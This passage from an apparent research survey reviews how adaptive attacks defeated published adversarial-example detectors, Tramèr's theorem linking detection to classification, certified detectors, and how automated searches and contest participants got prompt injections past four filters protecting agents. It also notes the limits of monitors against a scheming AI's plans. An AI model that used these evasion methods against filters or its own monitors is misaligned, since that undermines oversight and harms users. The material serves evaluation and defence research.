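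The published results contained another clue that the attack was not working properly. Hu and colleagues had run projected gradient descent with two common loss functions, which normally succeed about equally often. At one distortion limit, one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%. This happened because the code left out the sign operation in the formula for projected gradient descent, which made each step proportional to the gradient instead of fixed in size. For one of the two loss functions, the gradient can be as large as 1 when the classifier finds two labels about equally likely, and 0.00001 or less when it is confident. The attack therefore barely changed the pictures that the classifier was most confident about. Hu and colleagues said they had left the sign out on purpose. But their detector counted steps of the same procedure, so the count was a poor measure of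 how close a picture was to changing label. Tramèr and colleagues believe the detector would probably have been stronger with fixed-size steps.

Their own attack avoided a combined loss function altogether. They first made a confidently mislabelled picture $x'$ in the ordinary way, and then searched the straight line between it and the original $x$:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x.$$

The mistake is stable under noise close to $x'$ but takes too many steps to undo, while near the point where the label changes back it is easy to undo but unstable. A picture in between often passes both checks. Trying 1,000 points along the line sometimes missed it, so the attackers searched by repeatedly halving the interval, and started again with a new $x'$ if that failed. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the altered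 pictures.

### A detector that kept some of its robustness

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected to fail against a detector that Yin, Kolouri and Rohde published in 2020. Its design seemed sound. It consisted of a separate detector for each label, all trained adversarially. The "dog" detector, for example, learned to give high scores to photographs of dogs and low scores to everything else, including photographs an attacker had altered to raise its score.

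The system comes in two versions. In one, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label can reject the picture. The other uses only the detectors. It picks the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the picture if that score is low.

The inventors' adaptive attack contained one mistake. Against the version with a classifier, it altered a photograph until the classifier mislabelled it, then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong labels. If the classifier labelled a truck as a dog, for example, only the "dog" detector could reject the picture, but the attack might use the rest of its distortion to raise the "horse" detector's score. Against the version without a classifier, the attack could raise every detector's score by the same amount, which would leave the label unchanged.

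Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong label in advance and raised only the scores that mattered for that label. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, accuracy on attacked pictures fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version without one. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so the true figures are probably not much lower.

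An accuracy of 37% under attack is far higher than that of the other detectors, but lower than that of an ordinary classifier with full adversarial training and no detector.

### Results that should have looked wrong

Also in 2019, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma published a defence that combines three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detection step. They reported that standard attacks could not bring its accuracy on MNIST to zero, even when allowed to change each pixel by half its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, which leaves nothing to classify. The attacks' failure to reach zero accuracy is therefore better evidence that they were weak than that the defence was strong.

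Only one of the four scoring terms mattered. On CIFAR-10, the defence works from the features that a standard pre-trained network extracts from each picture. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures until these features matched those of a natural picture from another class. Everything the defence calculated from them then looked natural too, and the attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, each adversarial digit worked about 90% of the time, because randomness in the system made its answers vary. The system also mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered digits, so an attacker could resubmit the same unaltered digit until it got the wrong label.

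The fifth case is a detector for speech recognition by Yang and colleagues (2019). It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and flags the recording if the result differs too much from the start of the full transcript. Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, one of them nearly identical to the attack that Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. That attack did not always succeed even with no limit on distortion, which again suggests an error, since an attacker with no limit can drown out the original speech with noise. Tramèr and colleagues re-implemented the attack, and it succeeded every time. The median distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the same system without a detector.

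### Wasted distortion

In these cases the inventors' attacks failed for reasons particular to each defence. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, described a problem that can affect an attack on any detector. The usual method is to minimise a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}(x')+\lambda\, g(x').$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. The detector's output, $g$, is positive for pictures the detector flags. The attacker has to choose the weight $\lambda$.

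Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, and compare two altered photographs of a truck. The classifier labels the first a dog, and the image narrowly passes the detector, with $\mathcal{L}=0.1$ and $g=-0.1$. The classifier still labels the second a truck, but the detector rates it as extremely natural, with $\mathcal{L}=3$ and $g=-5$. Only the first is a successful attack, but the second has the lower total, −2 against 0, so the search treats it as the better result. The search has used its limited distortion to lower the detector's score further than the image needed to pass. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste.

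A $\lambda$ of 0.1 would put the successful picture ahead in this example. On another picture it might be too low, and the search would produce images that the classifier confidently mislabels but the detector flags. The attacker doesn't know the right value in advance, and a value that works at the start of a search may not work at the end.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried two remedies. In the *selective* attack, each step works only on whichever condition the picture does not yet meet. While the classifier is still right, the step reduces $\mathcal{L}$, and once the classifier is wrong, it reduces $g$. This rules out waste, but the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step may undo the one before. The *orthogonal* attack therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. When the step is meant to fool the classifier, it follows

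$$\nabla\mathcal{L}-\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g.$$

This direction is at right angles to $\nabla g$, so a small step along it hardly changes the detector's output.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the orthogonal attack on four detectors that had appeared at leading conferences, and the selective attack on three of them. The best known is the 2020 honeypot defence of Shan and colleagues, who train the classifier to respond strongly to a few small patterns they choose. This creates easy routes to a wrong label, and an attacker's search is likely to follow one of them. The resulting picture then activates the network in much the same way as the planted pattern does, and the detector flags it. The trap works very well against a careless attacker. When Bryniarski and colleagues used the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the detector scored a random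 adversarial picture above a random clean one 99.4% of the time.

Shan and colleagues had reported that attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. With the same limit on distortion, the orthogonal attack succeeded 100% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. Even if the operator rejected half of all natural pictures, 93% of the attacks would get through. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the attack pictures evaded their detector. The orthogonal attack avoided the trap by staying away from the easy routes, which it could do because it treated the detector's output as a second condition to meet.

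The other three detectors use different signals. Dense layer analysis, by Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network on the activity of the classifier's hidden layers, much as Metzen and colleagues had done. The sensitivity inconsistency detector of Tian and colleagues compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which is given a transformed version of the picture. Liu and colleagues used a method from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, to examine the differences between neighbouring pixels. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the detectors had a 5% false positive rate. The distortion limits are fractions of a pixel's full range, so 0.031 is about 8 levels out of 255.

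| Detector | Inventors' figure | Better of the two attacks, limit 0.01 | Better of the two attacks, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis (orthogonal attack only) | 3% | 99% | 100% |

The steganalysis result is the least certain because Bryniarski and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of that detector. They replaced its final classifier with a small neural network and tested only the simpler of its two sets of pixel statistics. For the other three detectors, they had the inventors' code and models.

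Neither attack was always better. At the lower limit, the orthogonal attack succeeded against dense layer analysis 37% of the time, and the selective attack 83%. An evaluator who had tried only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that the detector stopped most attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly to future defences.

### Automating the attacker

Most detectors will never be properly tested if each one needs an expert to spend days designing an attack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, from 2020, automates part of this work by running four attacks with no settings to adjust. Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, writes in a review in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than the defenses' inventors had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

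AutoAttack is not enough to evaluate a detector, because it tries to change a classifier's label and ignores any separate component that can reject the picture. It can also underestimate how weak a defence is when there is no detector. It had been run on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They concluded that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, arguing that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

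That argument applies to a fixed set of attacks, not to a language model that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do this unaided. They narrowed over 600,000 papers down to 211 that described varied defences with public code, and got the code of 46 to run. This gave them 51 implementations, and they added 24 tidy ones from a self-study course. The model receives the code, a distortion limit and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half. The collection covers image defences in general, including some detectors.

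In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their best combination of models broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The earlier version better shows where the models got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best on real defences, got 31 of the 51 running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have.

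Most of these failures were programming problems, so a defence that survived was not necessarily robust. A more fundamental failure was that the model never worked out how to fix gradients that were no use to an attack. Tramèr and colleagues had to design something new at that step. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the success rates no longer show what an automated attacker can do. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since even in early 2025 an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

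### Training on adaptive attacks

Inventors can also put adaptive attacks into the training of the detector, as Metzen and colleagues did in 2017. A recent example comes from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*. They leave the classifier as it is and train a copy of it, the verifier, to check its answers. During training, they repeatedly generate pictures that fool the classifier and mislead the current verifier, and teach the verifier to give the original label. In use, the classifier picks a label $\hat y$, and the system rejects the picture if

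$$A(x)=1-\pi(\hat y\mid x)$$

is above a threshold, where $\pi(\hat y\mid x)$ is the probability that the verifier gives to the same label.

When attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels and the false positive rate was about 5%, the verifier caught 39% to 47% of adaptive attacks, depending on the data set. Four simpler detectors each caught 0% to 2.4% of the attacks designed for them. At the 1% false positive rate that Carlini and Wagner recommend, the verifier caught 22% to 29%.

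The verifier's performance changed sharply when Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it against an attack with a different kind of limit, 3.0 on the Euclidean length of the whole change. It caught 62% of these attacks on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, but less than 3% on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On those two datasets, it flagged attacks less often than clean pictures.

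The size of the pictures may explain the difference. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture by 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows larger changes than any used to train the verifier. STL-10 pictures have nine times as many pixels. At full size, the same change has a length of about 5.2, well above the 3.0 limit. If this is right, the verifier learned to handle changes up to a certain size and offers little protection against larger ones.

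Nearly all of the verifier's success comes from training on adaptive attacks. Without this training, the chance that it would score a random adversarial CIFAR-10 picture above a random clean one fell from 82% to 1%. The paper's other new idea was to make the training attacks imitate the classifier's internal response to natural pictures. This improved the verifier's accuracy on clean pictures but made it slightly worse at detection.

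The same researchers now also use adaptive attacks to test a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another. The method, introduced in *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), is meant to avoid retraining the detector from scratch whenever the classifier changes.

Other recent work still relies on adaptive attacks designed for earlier defences, a habit that Tramèr and colleagues had criticised. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) concerns attackers who cannot see the weights and have to find an adversarial picture by submitting many slightly different ones. The detector keeps a history of queries and looks for such series. OARS, an adaptive attack built to beat earlier detectors of this type, still produced adversarial pictures, but only with a lot of added noise. The paper argues that any attempt to get round the detector would need similarly large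 changes, though a single attack designed for other detectors is weak evidence for that.

### Whether any detector has held up

Every detector that Carlini and Wagner, Tramèr and colleagues, or Bryniarski and colleagues attacked performed worse under attack than its inventors had claimed. Two resisted in part. Dropout forced attackers to distort CIFAR-10 photographs about five times as much, and the better version of Yin and colleagues' detectors was still 37% accurate under attack. Only its inventors have tested the new verifier.

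*SpaNN* (2025) is a smaller example of the same pattern. It presents a detector for adversarial patches, which change one area of a picture a lot instead of changing the whole picture slightly. The detector's inventors designed an adaptive attack against it and then tried the attack on other detectors. Although nobody had adapted the attack to Jedi or Themis, it reduced their detection rates well below what their own inventors had reported for attackers who knew the defence. SpaNN did better, but that result also comes from its inventors' own test.

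The published record probably makes detectors look somewhat worse than they are. Researchers tend to attack defences they expect to break, and a failed attack gives them little to publish. The 2020 study is less open to this objection because it reports results for every defence selected. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples, including detectors, that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Nobody has a matching count of serious attacks that failed, so there may be a robust detector that nobody has shown to be robust.

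Yin and colleagues' detectors and the new verifier both rely on adversarial training, which also makes ordinary classifiers more robust. Yin and colleagues' system was still less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained classifier with no detector. Detecting an adversarial picture may therefore be about as hard as labelling it correctly.

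## A theorem linking detection to classification, and fourteen claims checked against it

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with unlimited computing time can turn a detector that withstands changes of size $\epsilon$ into a classifier that withstands changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

Tramèr introduces the theorem with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a reported accuracy of 90% when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels. Defence B can also reject pictures, and its reported accuracy is 90% for changes of up to 8 levels. A specialist would have doubted A, because the best classifier of the time reached about 79%. B is harder to judge, because no detector had withstood attacks long enough to serve as a benchmark. But the theorem implies that anyone who believes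 the claim for B should also believe the claim for A, if the classifier's computing time is unlimited.

### What counts as a failure

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system $f$, which answers each input with a label or with $\bot$, meaning "rejected". The *robust risk with detection* is the share of natural inputs on which this system fails:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\ \text{for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon\Big].$$

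Here $x$ is a natural picture with correct label $y$, $\hat x$ is an altered version, and $d$ is the distance between them. The system must label the natural picture correctly, so it can't reject everything. It may reject an altered picture, but it must not accept one and mislabel it.

Suppose the system mislabels or rejects 5 out of 100 unaltered photographs, and an attacker can get a wrong label past it on 20 more. The risk is 25%, and the robust accuracy with detection is 75%. For a classifier that cannot reject anything, the formula gives the ordinary robust risk.

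### The construction and its proof

The new classifier runs the detector on the picture $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier copies the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and copies the detector's label for that picture. If there is none, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust up to distance $\epsilon$ on a photograph $x$ of a truck, and an attacker changes the photograph by at most $\epsilon/2$.

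1. If the detector accepts the altered picture $\hat x$, it must label it "truck", because $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$ of the original.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search cannot come up empty. The original photograph lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may find some other picture $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

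$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

The detector is robust up to $\epsilon$ and has accepted $x'$, so it must have labelled it "truck".

The classifier therefore correctly labels every photograph on which the detector was robust, even after any attack of size $\epsilon/2$. Its robust risk at $\epsilon/2$ is no higher than the detector's robust risk with detection at $\epsilon$, and it is at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered photographs.

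Engineers have long known the same relation in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets an invalid string such as 110 and can detect the error. The receiver corrects it by choosing the nearest valid codeword, which works after one flip but not after two, so the code can detect twice as many flips as it can correct. In Tramèr's construction, natural photographs are the codewords and the adversarial change is the noise.

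The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that rejects a picture if any picture within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. If this detector accepted an altered truck at distance $\epsilon$ from the original as a dog, every picture within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one would also be labeled a dog, including the one halfway back to the original. But that halfway picture is within $\epsilon/2$ of the original, so the robust classifier must label it a truck. The proof needs a halfway point, which exists under the usual pixel distances but not under some others. The detector also rejects natural photographs on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on unaltered pictures can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

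Together, the two results mean that, if computation is unlimited, being allowed to reject pictures only doubles the distance over which a classifier can be robust.

### Fourteen detectors against the best classifiers

The theorem lets reviewers check a detector's figures without attacking it. They can halve the distance and check whether any existing classifier performs that well there. Tramèr did this for fourteen published detectors. Where a paper did not report the robust risk with detection, Tramèr added up the system's ordinary error rate, the share of attacks it missed and its false positive rate. This sum can count the same picture twice, so it favours the detector by making its claim look more modest.

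For example, Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 that had an ordinary error rate of 5%, missed up to 19% of attacks of Euclidean length 4, and flagged up to 20% of clean photographs. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The theorem then implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy against attacks of length 2, where the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

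Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector implied an even higher figure. They reported the equivalent of 75% at distance 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that distance. The table lists these two detectors with those from earlier sections. Distances are Euclidean unless marked "per pixel".

| Detector | Images | Distance | Claimed accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the distance |
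|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 of the range per pixel | 98% | 94% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per pixel | 66% | 79% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10 | 26 levels per pixel | 80% | 44% |
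| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10 levels per pixel | 76% | 30% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26 levels per pixel | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the fourteen claims implied a classifier better than any that existed, most of them by a wide margin. The exceptions were Roth and colleagues' detector and one for ImageNet by Jha and colleagues. None of the papers mentioned that its method implied a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. If some of the inventors didn't mean to claim that much, their figures don't show robustness at all.

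Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. The figure Roth and colleagues reported was plausible by this standard, but an adaptive attack had already cut their detection rate to zero.

A detector that fails the check could still be sound, because the classifier it implies might be robust only by using unlimited computation. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely. The construction reuses the trained detector and needs no extra training data, and data seems to be what robust classifiers lack. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% accuracy under attack on their CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. The construction also uses its extra computation only after training, when it classifies an image.

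This is the weakest step between the theorem and the audit, and a recent theoretical result counts against it. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed a task on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size. The task is artificial, rests on cryptographic assumptions and, unlike image classification, has many valid answers to each question. For image defences, they cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues in which none of the tested methods that compute more at run time improved on fixed models. Tramèr's suspicion therefore still seems reasonable for images.

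### Detectors with guarantees

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given picture. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, wanted this guarantee because attackers had broken most earlier detectors. Their network has an extra label, "abstain". They start from the range of values each pixel could take after an attack and calculate, layer by layer, the range each label's score could take. The picture is safe if either the correct label or "abstain" beats every wrong label throughout that range.

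Tramèr compared this detector with the best certified classifier, which another group had published in 2020. The detector's certified accuracy was 37% at 8 brightness levels, and the classifier's was 39% at 4 levels. At 16 levels the detector's was 32%, and the classifier's was 33% at 8 levels. The match is close, but there are only two comparisons. Tramèr also points out that the theorem constrains certified defences less tightly, because with unlimited time one could certify any robust classifier by checking every picture in range.

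Progress since then has been modest. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) used several "abstain" labels instead of one. A standard attack that changes each pixel by up to 8 levels succeeded on 60.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 63.6% for the earlier detector. The new network failed to give the correct label for 56% of unaltered photographs.

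Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, looked for a construction efficient enough to use. They start from the margin, the top score's lead over the next. If the scores cannot change faster than some rate $L$ as the picture changes, an attack of length $\epsilon$ can shift the margin by at most $cL\epsilon$, where $c$ is a constant. An attack that makes the classifier label a truck "dog" must first erase the truck's lead, so the dog's lead cannot exceed $cL\epsilon$. Rejecting every picture with a margin of at most $cL\epsilon$ therefore catches every successful attack of length up to $\epsilon$, however the attacker made it.

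The detector also rejects natural pictures with small leads. At a distance of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. For ordinary networks, nobody knows a useful value of $L$, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each picture, and the guarantee then covers only some attacks. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every attack tested within the limit, but the guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them.

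### The price of a rejection

Tramèr's measure never counts rejecting an altered picture as an error, however slight the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, consider this a serious flaw. They tested a detector that scored 75.5% on MNIST by this measure, with changes of up to 0.4 of a pixel's range. For 99.3% of the test digits, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to trigger a rejection. A self-driving car that rejected images of road signs this easily would repeatedly need human help.

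Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than some fraction $\alpha$ of the limit. At $\alpha=0$ this is Tramèr's measure, and at $\alpha=1$ rejecting any altered picture counts as a failure. For tasks with two labels, they proved that a system meets this standard if it rejects pictures within $\delta\epsilon$ of the border between the labels and its underlying classifier is robust at distance

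$$\epsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\epsilon\}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ and $\delta=\tfrac12$, this gives $\epsilon/2$, as in Tramèr's converse. In general, the best choice of $\delta$ gives $\epsilon'=(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. A system that must tolerate changes of up to half the limit therefore needs a classifier robust at three quarters of it, and the advantage of detection vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

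In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) use the converse to build a defence. Their defender waits for the whole batch of test pictures, adapts the model to them, and may then reject some. They report 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8 levels, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same distance. Tramèr's theorem assumes a fixed detector, so it does not strictly apply. As a rough check, 73.9% is believable because a classifier had already reached 79% at 4 levels, half that distance.

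### Why the proof stops at pictures

The search in the construction is infeasible in practice. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can change by up to 4 levels either way, there are about $10^{2931}$ pictures to check. A gradient search might find an accepted one quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to. Tramèr doubts that this approach can ever yield an efficient version.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some natural measures of an attack's size violate it. Tramèr's example is the adversarial patch, whose size is the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Adding a small patch to one corner of a picture and then another to the opposite corner takes two small steps, but no single small patch turns the original into the result.

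The theorem doesn't carry over to an email agent, even though text has a true distance, which is the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Suppose an agent with an injection filter withstood every change of up to 20 words, because the agent did the right thing or the filter blocked the message. If the theorem applied, its proof would give an agent that withstands changes of up to 10 words without a filter. But the theorem assumes that a small change leaves the right answer unchanged. That holds for a photo of a truck with every pixel off by 8 levels, but changing one word in an email can move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, and the agent should then act differently. So no useful agent could be robust, in the theorem's sense, to even a one-word change. Considering only changes that plant an instruction doesn't fix the proof, because its search could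 still land on the Thursday email.

Any limit on the number of words would also be arbitrary. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers needed a limit because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. Attackers on language models can write what they like, because a harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input was. Someone planting an injection may control an entire web page. Rando and colleagues accept that researchers could define bounded toy versions of the problem, such as attacks that only add a prefix of fixed length, but a theorem about those would not cover an attacker who writes more.

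A scheming AI's plan fits the theorem even less well. The AI writes the plan from scratch, so there is no natural original to measure a change from. The monitor also has to separate harmful plans from harmless ones, however similar they look. Two bank transfers may differ only in the account number, and one may be theft. The theorem therefore cannot show that a good injection filter or monitor is out of reach, or that a claim to have built one is suspicious.

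Gluch and colleagues studied attackers who may submit any input. They proved that every classification task learnable within certain limits has an attack, a defence, or both, that works against all opponents with much less computing power. If the stronger party has resources $S$, its opponents have less than about $\sqrt S$, such as a thousand units against a million. The attack is a single one that fools all the weaker defenders with inputs they cannot tell from natural ones. The defence, against every weaker attacker, either answers mostly correctly or flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

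Gluch and colleagues also describe a task where the attacker wins. Each natural input contains a bit in plain view and the same bit in encrypted form. The correct answer is the encrypted bit, but because the two match, a defender can learn to read the visible one instead. The attacker then sends inputs in which the visible bit is random, and a defender who cannot break the encryption gets about half of them wrong without noticing anything odd. Nobody has shown which of the two cases applies to prompt injection in general. However, Gluch and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Ball and colleagues that, for particular language models, there can be adversarial prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones.

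## Classifiers that filter prompt injections and misuse

Theoretical work hasn't settled whether a good injection filter is possible, so the evidence has to come from attacks on filters in use, which have mostly succeeded. Related classifiers that stop users from getting a model's help with weapons have resisted attacks better.

### How an injection filter works

Most injection filters are small language models. A developer starts with a model already trained on ordinary text, often a relative of BERT, which Google released in 2018. The developer then trains it on harmless prompts and known attacks to score how likely a new text is to be an attack. These filters take little compute to run. The larger version of PromptGuard 2, a filter from Meta, has 86 million parameters. It might protect a Llama model with 70 billion, about 800 times as many.

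In an agent, the filter typically reads each web page, email or file before the main model does. If the filter's score is above the threshold, the system withholds the text or stops with a standard refusal. Some systems also run a filter on the main model's output.

Developers often combine the classifier with older methods. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes hand-written lists of suspicious patterns and databases of past attacks against which each new text is compared. Both work best on attacks that resemble earlier ones. Munirathinam, an independent researcher who maintains a free filter called prompt-shield, tested the filter's patterns on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. They caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler ones hidden in other material.

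Trained classifiers handle rewording better, and their published scores can look excellent. PromptSentinel-X, a 2026 filter, was 98.5% accurate on 465 test texts, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. But Munirathinam points out that its training and test texts were of the same kind. Gong and colleagues' image detector scored over 99% on a test that was similarly close to its training data.

### Four filters against an attacker who adapts

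Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image detectors, later joined researchers from several AI companies to attack defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes their attacks on twelve defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

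Four of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested were injection filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Each protected an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with injections planted in the material the agent's tools return. The tests used 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

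The attacker was an automated search. One language model proposed injections, another rated how close each came to working, and the first used the ratings to improve its next proposals, for up to 800 attempts per case. The search had access to the agent's output, whether the filter had flagged the text, and the filter's confidence score. It did not use the filter's weights or gradients, so it had less information than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attacker. Someone who plants an injection on a web page would normally see none of this feedback, but anyone can download three of the four filters and test injections on their own copy.

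The table compares the search with a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
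| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard did best, stopping the fixed attack completely and lowering the success rate of the search. But with PIGuard the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. Nasr and colleagues measure the harm from false alarms by this loss rather than by a false positive rate per text. An agent may read many texts during one task, so even a modest false positive rate can be disruptive. If a task involves ten texts and the filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, about 40% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' small gains in robustness would remain if operators raised the thresholds enough to make the agents useful again.

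PromptGuard hardly interfered with ordinary work, but it stopped few attacks. Even the fixed attack worked 26% of the time with the filter, compared with 30% without it.

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even when there was no filter. Anyone who tested a filter with that model and that attack would have found that it let nothing through, whatever the filter did. The search succeeded against the unprotected model 75% of the time. (The higher figure with Protect AI comes from a slightly different set of cases.)

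The filters did make the attacker work harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 attempts without a filter, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. That is little extra work for an automated attacker. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks.

Many of the successful injections resembled the routine messages that an office agent handles and contained nothing plainly hostile. A filter that sees only the message can't compare it with the user's request, so to catch these injections it would have to flag many ordinary messages too.

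Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Even under the strictest conditions, they produced 123 injections that got past the filters.

The contest and the search shared 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search broke 69% of them, and the contestants together broke all 29. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people could attempt each challenge while the search had one run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

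Most individual submissions failed, but their success rates are a poor measure of how well the filters work. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The two groups of submissions may have come from people with different levels of skill or practice.

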